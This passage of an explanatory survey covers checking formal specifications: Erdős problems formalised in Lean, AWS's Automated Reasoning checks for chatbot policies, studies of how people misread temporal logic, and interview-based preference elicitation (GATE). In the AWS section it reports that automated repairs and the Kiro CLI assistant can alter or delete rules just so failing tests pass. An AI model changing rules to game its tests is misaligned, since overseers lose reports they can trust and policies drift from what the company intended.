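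Automatic tests catch some errors earlier. For the integer sequences, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms before it could attempt the conjecture. Those tests would catch a sequence that starts at the wrong place, but not a misstated conjecture about a correctly defined sequence. Provers can also expose statements that are too strict. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system worked through several chapters of a textbook Tao had written in Lean and found four exercises that were false as written, with a counterexample for each.

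Buzzard's suspicion of short proofs was justified for problem 124, but it is only a rule of thumb. James Hanson, another participant in that discussion, objected that no theorem requires interesting results to have long proofs, and that even Fermat's Last Theorem might have an elementary three-page one. The rule also misses errors that leave a problem hard. In problem 75, Erdős asked about infinite graphs that need a certain infinite number of colours, but one of his papers omitted a limit on the number of points in the graph, and the website copied the paper accurately. Aletheia's solution used a graph with far more points than Erdős had intended, and the argument was difficult enough that it did not look suspicious. Feng, Trinh and colleagues learned of the error only when they consulted outside experts.

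### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Hundreds of people can read a conjecture and recognise when it is misstated, whereas only the person who asks for a program to remove duplicates can judge what they meant. Mathematicians also share a vocabulary, and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines terms such as "prime" and "upper density". A typical Erdős problem therefore takes only a few lines to state, and a reader can compare those lines with the English text that Formal Conjectures prints beside them. Business rules and robot instructions rarely come with agreed definitions or volunteers to check them.

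The advantage shrinks in areas where Mathlib has few definitions. Buzzard's example is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem, which says that two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve are equal. When he wrote in November 2025, Mathlib defined the curves but neither quantity. Anyone stating the conjecture in Lean would first have had to define both, and experts would have had to check those definitions as carefully as the statement itself.

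## Turning company policies into logic with Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Since August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has sold a service called Automated Reasoning checks that turns company policy documents into formal specifications. It is for companies whose chatbots answer questions about matters like refunds, mortgages or staff benefits. A company uploads its policy document, and language models translate it into rules. Staff then test, correct and approve the rules, which they can do without knowing any logic. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then compares the chatbot's answers with the rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only reports its findings. The company's own software decides whether to show an answer, rewrite it or ask the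 user for more details.

### Parental leave, from sentence to logic

The running example in the documentation is a policy that gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* turns it into three variables:

- isFullTime, which is true or false;
- tenureMonths, a whole number;
- eligibleForParentalLeave, which is true or false.

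One rule connects them:

(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot answers yes. Several language models separately translate the exchange into premises (isFullTime is true, tenureMonths is 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave is true). If enough of the translations match, the solver checks the claim. Here the result is "valid", because the claim follows from the rule. A claim is "invalid" if the rules contradict it, and "satisfiable" if they allow it without requiring it. "Impossible" means the premises conflict with each other or with the rules.

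This rule makes some people eligible without making anyone ineligible, so if the chatbot promises leave to a full-time employee with 3 months' service, the result is only "satisfiable". For the result to be "invalid", the policy also needs a rule that full-time employees with 12 months' service or less are not eligible.

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* discusses a policy that wrongly gives leave to every full-time employee. It lists two possible fixes, adding the 12-month condition to the existing rule or adding the second rule, but neither is enough alone. Adding only the condition leaves the wrong promise "satisfiable". Adding only the second rule means that one rule grants leave to new full-time employees while the other denies it, so any question about them returns "impossible".

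The same guide describes a source document that requires "12+ months", but the guide's corrected rule requires more than 12 months. An employee who has just completed 12 months therefore qualifies under the document but not under the rule. If the policy also contained the second rule, the service would mark a refusal to this employee as valid.

A worse mistake is to leave out the "if" part and write only

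eligibleForParentalLeave

The solver treats this as true of everyone, including a part-time employee who started yesterday. It would approve a chatbot's answer if it told this person yes, and flag the correct answer, no. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* reserves such unconditional statements for limits that always hold, such as an account balance never being negative.

### Two kinds of test

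AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends starting with generated scenarios. A scenario is a set of values that the rules allow, such as a full-time employee with 3 months' service who is eligible for leave. The customer gives it a thumbs up if it could really happen. If not, they give it a thumbs down and explain why, and the service proposes a change to the rules. The leave scenario would show that the second rule is missing. Because the test involves no chatbot text, any fault found is in the rules, not in the translation.

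But scenarios show only what the rules allow, so they can't show a situation that the rules wrongly exclude. This happened with Ryanair's refund policy, a case study in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). The policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The models turned both passages into rules without exceptions. Under those rules, a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated both must and must not get a refund, so no scenario can include such a passenger.

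A question-and-answer test about such a passenger did expose the conflict, returning "impossible" and naming the two rules responsible. Each test consists of a user's question, a chatbot's answer and the result the customer expects. These tests also catch translation errors, such as "2 years" becoming 2 months instead of 24, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to ask about.

Either kind of test can miss an idea that the policy has no variable for. AWS's example is a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may still return "valid". It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but the gap could go unnoticed unless someone reads that list.

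### When the service writes the tests and the repairs

At the launch, customers wrote their own question-and-answer tests. In November 2025, the service began generating some of them from the uploaded document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). Since June 2026, it has also proposed changes that would make failing tests pass, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The customer sees these changes beside the old and new test results, and they take effect only if the customer accepts them.

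AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes the repair of a leave policy that fails one of its four tests. In that test, a chatbot tells a part-time employee who has worked for 8 months that they qualify for parental leave. The service returns "valid" because a rule grants leave to anyone who has worked for at least 6 months. The customer asks for a rule excluding part-time employees, and the service proposes adding it and deleting the 6-month rule. All four tests then pass, and the customer accepts the changes.

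Only the deleted rule supported the claim of eligibility. Unless the policy has another rule for full-time employees, no rule now makes anyone eligible. A chatbot that correctly promises leave to a full-time employee with five years' service would then get "satisfiable" instead of "valid". The old rule contradicted the new one, so the service had to change it, but it could have limited the rule to full-time employees instead of deleting it. Evidently none of the other three tests checked whether a full-time employee qualifies.

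AWS advises customers to "Trust Test results over the diff", which is the list of changed rules. In this example, the test results were perfect, and the customer could have seen the problem only in the diff. The same post warns that repairs are designed to pass tests and can pull a rule away from the source document. It recommends comparing "fidelity reports" from before and after a repair, which score how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. AWS tells customers to look for a drop in the accuracy score, but deleting a rule needn't lower that score, since the remaining rules may all be accurate. The coverage score is more likely to fall.

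A separate repair mode rewrites the descriptions that models use to translate a chatbot's answers into logic, without needing the source document or any tests. In AWS's example, tenureMonths is first described as the number of months the employee has worked. The proposed description is the number of complete months the employee has been "continuously employed", with a note on converting years to months. The note makes translation more reliable, but "continuously" could change who gets leave. An employee who worked for ten months, left, and returned six months ago has 16 months' tenure under the old description and 6 under the new one. The company may well mean continuous employment, but the tool could have asked the user instead of proposing that definition.

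Customers can also discuss repairs with a chat assistant, Kiro CLI. It can explain why a test fails and suggest new rules, but AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* warns that it may fit a rule too closely to one example. If asked to make a test about homework pass, it might propose a rule that no homework is ever acceptable, which would pass the test but make the policy useless.

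### What the customer's approval adds

Tests that a model writes can repeat the mistakes in its rules and so miss them, as LeetProof's did. Repairing the rules to pass those tests adds no information about what the company wants. A customer who approves the rules after looking only at the test results adds none either, because their approval means only that they had no reason to object.

Customers contribute their own knowledge when they reject a scenario and explain why, write a test and decide what its result should be, or compare a changed rule with what the company actually does. All of this takes time, and AWS is automating more of the work around it. TheNote's *Agent Skills for Automated Reasoning policies in Amazon Bedrock* describes add-ons that let a coding agent build, review, test and deploy a policy.

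Some questions can't be settled from the document. Ryanair's policy mentions a possible refund when a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. It also covers a death before the day of travel, but doesn't specify what happens if the death is on the day itself. A model can choose an answer and write tests to match, but Bayless and colleagues argue that "only humans with authority can provide the definitive interpretation".

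In their case study, several hours of human correction raised the number of correct answers the service approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and lowered the number of wrong answers it approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and only about a third of the test questions were held out during the corrections. The study doesn't mention Ryanair being involved, so the people who settled the ambiguities were probably researchers, who can make a policy consistent but can't decide what the airline meant.

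### What the 99% figure measures

AWS has advertised an accuracy of "up to 99%" since the launch. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the figure without data, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". The post on repairs defines it more narrowly as the share of findings that are correct once the models have translated the text unambiguously.

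Under this definition, the figure excludes ambiguous translations, and "correct" means correct according to the rules. If a company's rules mistakenly made everyone eligible for leave, "valid" would count as a correct finding even when its chatbot wrongly promised leave to a part-time employee.

Amazon's technical paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* by An, Bayless and colleagues, reports a related measurement for a newer version of the service. The researchers started from 391 questions about 59 documents, with answers labelled by people. They produced most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing a claim. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 incorrect or unsupported ones. The service judged each answer three times, using rules that no person had corrected.

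| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were not wrongful approvals | 1,679 of 1,689 | 99.4% |
| Correct answers that the service approved | 169 of 1,131 | 14.9% |
| Approvals that were right | 169 of 179 | 94.4% |
| All decisions that were right | 717 of 1,689 | about 42% |

The paper calls the first measure "soundness" and uses it as its headline result. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, and one that approved every answer from a chatbot that was right 99% of the time would score 99%.

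An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score better on this measure by withholding approval, and they also report the other figures. They argue that a company with thousands of conversations a day most needs to know how often the service will approve a wrong answer. An answer that isn't approved can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff. That priority makes sense for a bank or an insurer. On the same questions, three language-model judges who had to agree made three times as many wrongful approvals as the service. But "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a misleading description of a service that missed 85% of the correct responses in Amazon's own test.

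This test does give some evidence about the rules, because the labels came from people who had read the documents, and a rule that was too loose could make the service approve a wrong answer. A missing or overly strict rule usually just stops the service from approving a correct answer, which doesn't affect the 99.4%. An and colleagues also note that their mechanically altered answers may not resemble real chatbot mistakes.

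The paper's main example shows that how one phrase is read can change the answer. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. They can also pay up to half the price with credit, which costs 60 cents per dollar and comes in steps of $5, but using credit reduces the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior has $35.40, and the chatbot tells them it isn't enough.

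Two Claude models agreed with the chatbot, but the solver found a way for the senior to get in. With credit, the price is $38.125. The senior buys $15 of credit for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash, which comes to $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. This assumes the tax applies to what the visitor spends. If it applies to the price of admission instead, the total is about $35.94, no other amount of credit is cheap enough, and the chatbot was right. The solver did the arithmetic correctly for the rules it had, but it can't determine how the park intended the tax to apply.

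No independent evaluation of the service appears to have been published, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the test data isn't public. Research on other systems has examined more directly whether formal rules match the meaning of the original text. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model formalize a passage of Texas law, translate the result back into English and formalize it again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, the model has made a mistake. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the rule is correct, because a model that read "12+ months" as "more than 12 months" would produce the same wrong rule both times.

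Mistakes in the rules will matter more when the rules control actions as well as checking answers. In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to help companies define and enforce rules for AI agents. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Delta Air Lines is working with it on rebooking flights.

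## Whether people can check a formal specification

Most of the dialogues described above end with a person approving a formula, a list of rules or a sentence that stands for them. Researchers often assume that people can check formulas because formulas are short and exact. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence in 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. So they ran an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, where participants judged specifications correctly less than half the time.

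### The capture-the-flag experiment

Participants had to decide whether a robot that obeys a specification will always win a game. The blue team has to reach a flag on a grid and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never move. For each case, participants saw the starting positions and a specification in signal temporal logic, and chose one of three answers:

- valid, because every plan that meets the specification wins;
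- invalid, because no plan can meet it;
- invalid, because some plan meets it and still loses.

A made-up specification shows what they had to watch for. Suppose the robot starts at home and must satisfy

F[0,20] flag ∧ F[0,30] home

The formula requires the robot to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and at home at some point in the first 30. It doesn't require a round trip, though it sounds as if it does. The robot is at home at step 0, so it meets the second condition before it moves, and it can then walk to the flag, stay there and lose. The formula also doesn't require the robot to stay away from the red robots.

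The 62 participants included volunteers from the general public and experts from formal methods research groups. They learned the rules and the notation, then practised on questions with feedback. Each judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60, and earned 67 cents for every correct answer. The specifications appeared as formulas, English text with one condition per line, or decision trees.

Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The format made no significant difference. *The Illusion of Understanding* (Foy, 2023) quotes Siu as putting accuracy at around 45% for all three. The specifications were short, at most 49 symbols, or no more than a paragraph of text.

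Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the average participant. Participants did tend to answer "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The programmers who judged model-written postconditions for Kaufman and colleagues had a similar weakness.

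Confidence was almost no guide to accuracy. Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better than the rest, but they were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. This group is small, but the result suggests that asking experts whether they are sure wouldn't catch many mistakes.

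Siu and colleagues don't apply the 45% figure to engineers at work, who know their systems and would face worse consequences for a mistake. The task was also demanding because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allows, although anyone who approves a specification is approving all of those plans.

### How people misread temporal logic

Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation, since the English text didn't help. People who know the symbols also misread formulas. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students on a university logic course and researchers who had used linear temporal logic. When asked to describe short formulas in English, one class of 57 students got 23% of the answers wrong, and 29 researchers got 15% wrong. Writing formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for the students and 28% for the researchers.

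One of the formulas was about a red light:

G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red))

Whenever the light is on, it must be off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Several people described this as a light that blinks forever. The formula allows that, but it also allows the other two behaviours below.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinks from the start | on | off | on | off | on | off | keeps blinking |
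| Starts late | off | off | off | on | off | on | keeps blinking |
| Never comes on | off | off | off | off | off | off | stays off |

The formula requires the light to blink from the moment it comes on, but it doesn't require the light to come on. The specification is too loose, because a dead bulb would satisfy it. An engineer who wanted a blinking warning light could still approve the formula, having assumed without noticing that it requires the light to come on.

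"Until" caused more trouble. About half of that class, and nine of eleven students in a later round, wrongly believed that "x until y" can hold even if y never happens. When asked to write that the light is on in exactly one state, two formal methods researchers made the same mistake as 15 students. They wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires only that the light is on at some step and off at every later step, so it also allows the light to be on at earlier steps.

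*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent data from an online tutor built around these mistakes. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of its questions and got 23% wrong. The most common mistake was to assume an "always" that wasn't there, such as reading G(x → y) as G(x → G y). In the braking example, a developer who wanted the autopilot to stay off permanently once the brake was engaged could mistakenly accept a formula that only requires it to be off while the brake is engaged.

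### What a yes is worth

When a dialogue ends with the question "is this what you meant?", someone who has read their own intent into the formula will give the same answer as someone who understands it. The capture-the-flag participants leaned towards approval even though they had no stake in the specifications. A person who has just spent ten minutes answering questions may be even more inclined to believe that the result contains their answers.

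A rough calculation shows that such approval might add little. Suppose that 20 of every 100 final specifications are wrong (an invented number) and that people judge them as accurately as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study judged postconditions. They would accept about 59 of the 80 correct specifications and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. About 15% of the approved specifications would then be wrong, down from 20% before the review. People would also have rejected about 21 correct specifications.

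### Judging behaviour instead of formulas

People may not need to read formulas if they can judge behaviour instead, as they do with distinguishing traces. Siu and colleagues suggest showing examples alongside a specification, or offering several specifications to choose from.

Some evidence suggests that examples are easier. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up to the work on misconceptions, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave the same people several kinds of task.

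| Share of answers that were wrong | Deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at a specialist symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Students new to temporal logic | 27% | 48% | 66% |

Guessing accounts for part of the gap, because someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. But a dialogue can make the task easier than it was in these surveys by leaving the formula to software and asking the person only about the behaviour, as TiCoder does with programs.

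*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a second study from Lincoln Laboratory, tested whether people can find for themselves the example needed to reveal a fault in a specification. The game was similar, but the only answers were valid and invalid, so guessing would score 50%. One group of participants just judged ten specifications. Two other groups first had to draw three winning runs that obeyed the specification to call it valid, or one losing run that obeyed it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification.

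| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged without drawing runs | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. With 55 participants in total, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but any such benefit would have come with a large increase in time, since drawing the runs roughly doubled it. Confidence was again not a reliable sign of whether an answer was right.

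Drawing three winning runs is weak evidence that a specification is correct, because a specification with a loophole usually allows many winning runs too. People who accepted a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it than people who rejected one. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification. Some participants therefore probably rejected a faulty specification because of a losing run that it already ruled out, and were right only by luck.

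One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and checking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do this search and show people the edge cases, such as runs that only just satisfy the formula. For the made-up specification above, it could show the robot still standing at the flag when time runs out, which people could recognise as a loss without using logic. Their experiment didn't test this idea, so its disappointing result is evidence against asking people to invent examples, but much weaker evidence about showing them well-chosen ones.

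### Test cases written from the requirement

A program that finds examples from a formula doesn't use the original request. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) instead had GPT-5 write test cases directly from requirements. The specifications were in Alloy, a language for describing structures such as which people teach or take which courses. For each requirement, GPT-5 wrote some situations that a correct specification should allow and some that it should reject.

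One requirement was that only students can be enrolled in courses. The most common mistake among the researchers' own students was to write that no professor is enrolled in any course. GPT-5 wrote one test with an enrolled student, to be allowed, and another with an enrolled professor who is not a student, to be rejected. The mistaken rule passes both. Two other people would expose it:

- Someone who is both a professor and a student may enrol, but the mistaken rule forbids it.
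- Someone who is neither may not enrol, but the mistaken rule allows it.

The rule is therefore too strict and too loose at once, and a person could see both faults without reading any Alloy.

Larger sets of tests caught more mistakes. Cunha and Macedo ran the tests on thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted. One test of each kind per requirement missed an average of 38% of the wrong specifications, while five of each kind missed 6%. In a typical run, about 96% of GPT-5's tests were correct.

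The 6% excludes every requirement for which GPT-5 wrote even one faulty test, so it leaves out the cases where the model misunderstood the requirement. One requirement was that a professor cannot teach colleagues. The reference specification defined colleagues as professors who teach a course together, but in all three runs GPT-5 took the word to mean any other professor, as many students had. The person who wrote the rule could have corrected this on seeing the tests, but the study scored the tests against a hidden reference and had no people judge them. It therefore shows that a model can write revealing examples, but not how often a person would judge them correctly.

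Another automatic check tightens specifications without asking a person to judge examples. In *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes specifications for existing C programs, and software then makes altered versions of each program that behave differently. If a specification accepts too many altered versions, the model has to strengthen it. This would catch a specification that rules out almost nothing. But the check treats the existing program as correct, so if the program does the wrong thing, a stronger specification only describes the wrong behavior more precisely.

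### Explanations in plain language

Explanations can cover behaviour that the chosen examples don't show. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) translate generated Python code into structured English, mostly using fixed rules instead of having a model write the translation.

Two experienced programmers reviewed failures from two models on 148 difficult programming tasks to judge how many a reader with no knowledge of Python could recognise in the English version. They judged that such a reader could recognise 156 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 191 failures and 169 of Claude Opus 4.7's 203. In most of these cases, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough. The largest group of recognisable failures, 44 to 47%, came from points the request had left open, such as whether to keep certain records or filter them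 out.

However, the programmers also had the code, the tests and the error message. They were judging whether a known mistake was visible in the text, which is much easier than finding one. The English versions of the capture-the-flag specifications also contained every loophole, and participants still missed them.

Yuan and colleagues don't expect users to read the whole text. A model compares it with the request, highlights suspicious lines and asks a question about each one. The user can take the model's suggestion, keep the text or add a comment. After this process and some automatic checks, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the setting. This large improvement comes from the highlighting, answers, repairs and checks together, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes users would notice in lines the model hadn't highlighted. The model's choice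 of questions therefore still matters a great deal.

### Finding errors and liking the tool

Users' own accounts also support the use of examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates signals that satisfy a formula so that its writer can notice where the formula differs from what they meant. The researchers used it to revise their own formulas for dangerous driving scenarios, and found it useful even for people with a background in logic. They had a real task and knew what they wanted, so their experience is some evidence that the tool helps. But they didn't count the errors that users found and missed with and without it.

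People's preferences can be a poor substitute for measuring how accurately they check a specification. After the capture-the-flag experiment, participants tended to rate the English text above the formulas and the decision trees, and several said that it helped to see the symbols spelled out, but they were no more accurate with the English text.

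## Interviewing people about their preferences with GATE

Researchers can also test a dialogue by checking whether its transcript predicts how the person decides new cases, which doesn't require anyone to judge a specification. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin et al., 2023) used this test for Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews a person about what they want. A model then reads the transcript and predicts the person's decisions.

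GATE keeps the transcript in ordinary language rather than turning it into a formula, so it tests the elicitation step without the Lean errors that complicated the Verina experiment. One of its three tasks comes close to programming. Participants described what a valid email address looks like, and the interviewing model's instructions mentioned developing a format checker, but no model wrote one.

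### The interview and the test

GPT-4 ran the interviews, which lasted five minutes. Before each question it received a description of the task and the conversation so far, with an instruction to ask whatever would reveal the most. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question:

- invented examples to judge, such as whether the person would read an article about fusion cuisine;
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness;
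- open-ended questions, such as what the person does in their free time and why.

The study assigned each of its 388 participants to one task and one method. After the interview, they decided whether they would read each of 16 articles, whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in each of 28 situations, or whether each of 54 strings looked like a well-formed email address. For comparison, other participants had up to five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, two further groups labelled real articles as interesting or not.

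GPT-4 then read each transcript, paragraph or set of labels and estimated the probability that the person would answer yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person answered yes and 0.2 if they answered no. The researchers tracked the rise in average score after each minute and calculated the area under the resulting curve. An interview that produced useful information in the first minute therefore rated higher than one that reached the same score only in the fifth.

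### Where GATE won and where it only matched

The results come from the final version of the study, which Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) published under the same title.

| Task | Open-ended questions against a written paragraph | Open-ended questions against labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing articles | better | better |
| Judging theft of bread | no significant difference | not tested |
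| Recognising email addresses | better | not tested |

Much of GATE's advantage was speed. After the full five minutes, it still tended to score higher, but the differences were often not significant. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, though the difference could be noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted user@domain.edu, so a checker built from that paragraph would have been too strict. Writers also overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

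When Li and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4o, read the old transcripts, GATE kept its lead in the article task but lost ground on email addresses. They blame "noisy" answers, such as that of a participant who said no when asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign. GPT-4o predicted that this person would reject user@domain.edu, but the person accepted it. The two answers are consistent, because someone who thinks a period is optional can accept an address that has one. The participant may have given a clear answer that GPT-4o misread, so even without a formal language, a low score can reflect poor interpretation of a good interview.

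### Longer interviews and newer models

GPT-4 is long out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest newer test, and its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to make the predictions. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, covering a fixed list of topics and adding its own follow-up questions. Participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart.

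| What the prediction used | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short self-description written by the person | 59.7% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

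As in GATE, the interview did much better than the self-description, although it took far longer. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. But a fixed questionnaire did as well as the interview. Questionnaires have an advantage at predicting answers to similar questions, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, the result is better evidence for asking people questions than for letting a model choose the questions.

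The interviews did not help predict what people did in economic games with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not capture how they act when they have something at stake. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a related gap among 1,396 people who said which qualities they valued in AI responses and then rated some responses. Their ratings were linked to features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting, at least as strongly as to measurable signs of the qualities it had asked about.

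Some follow-up work uses simulated people. *TO-GATE* (2025), for example, trains a model to ask better questions, but acknowledges that its simulated conversations may differ from real ones. Li and colleagues had already simulated participants by giving GPT-4 invented personalities. These simulated participants ranked the methods much as real people did for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgments.

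### Why prediction is better evidence than acceptance

Being asked questions can make people more willing to accept the result, even when it is wrong. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant responded. Two of every three responses broke a requirement displayed on the screen. For instance, a participant who said they wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so, but with delivery in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

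| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

Part of the increase was reasonable, since the responses given after questions followed the preferences people had just stated. But people who had answered questions named the fault less often when it concerned a topic they had been asked about (23%) than another topic (37%). A question about installation seems to have reassured them about the whole installation plan, including the part they hadn't discussed.

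Prediction avoids this problem because the person decides each new case without seeing the model's forecast. An interview that leaves someone feeling understood scores well only if its transcript helps predict their later decisions. The errors also show how the model misreads the person's intent. Its interpretation is too loose if it predicts yes and the person says no, and too strict in the opposite case.

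In GATE's version of the test, participants could look back at their transcripts while deciding the new cases, so the transcripts could have influenced their answers. Li and colleagues told them to ignore the transcript if it clashed with their intuition, but couldn't check whether they did.

### Discovering a preference or creating one

One of GATE's sample questions is whether a starving person may steal bread that would otherwise go to waste. A participant who has never thought about waste might decide on the spot that it matters, then apply the same rule to a new case a few minutes later. The model would predict that decision correctly, just as it would if she had held this view for years. If the interviewer had asked about the baker's lost income instead, she might have formed a different rule, and the model might have predicted her decisions equally well.

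Li and colleagues found no sign that the interviews influenced people's answers. In each test case, a similar share of people answered yes whether they had been interviewed or had written a paragraph. This is evidence against a strong push in one direction. But if interviews turn five people from no to yes and five others from yes to no, the share stays the same, and that is plausible when everyone gets different questions. The paragraph writers had also just spent time thinking about the subject, and nobody recorded anyone's views beforehand. With about 30 writers per task, a gap of ten percentage points on a single case could easily be chance. Participants did report that the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of, especially about theft and email addresses.

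Psychologists have long argued that people often form preferences while answering. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of research in which equivalent ways of asking produced systematically different answers. In the best-known case, people choose between a bet with a high chance of a small prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. Many choose the first, but many of the same people set a higher selling price on the second. An interviewer who asked about choices and one who asked about prices would record opposite preferences, yet each could predict answers to more questions of the same kind.

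Slovic compares three views of preference to three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. More recently, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which changing only the wording of the question produced preferences that better fit a theory the researchers had chosen in advance.

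The third umpire's view, that preferences are constructed, has critics. *The Synthesis of Preference* discusses the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson's argument that people also have inherent preferences, and proposes studying both kinds. *Values and preferences* points out that the dispute depends on what "constructed" means. If it only means sensitive to context, then every preference is constructed. For a specification, the narrower question is whether a different reasonable interview would have led the same person to different requirements.

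Testing that would require randomly assigning people to different interviews, recording their views beforehand and asking again later. Park and colleagues did the last part, asking again after two weeks. Predictions based on their interviews were still more accurate than those based on short self-descriptions when scored against the later answers, so the interviews had captured more than a passing mood. But everyone was interviewed before answering the survey, so the study can't show what people would have said without the interview.

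A system can also predict people's current answers accurately without capturing preferences they would stand by. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 interview 30 people about their taste in photographs. Their system, which also learned from each person's ratings, predicted that person's ratings of other photographs more closely than the person's own later ratings matched the originals. This is impressive as prediction but weak evidence that people would endorse the predicted preferences, because the system may be reproducing answers they would later change.

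### Criteria that change during grading

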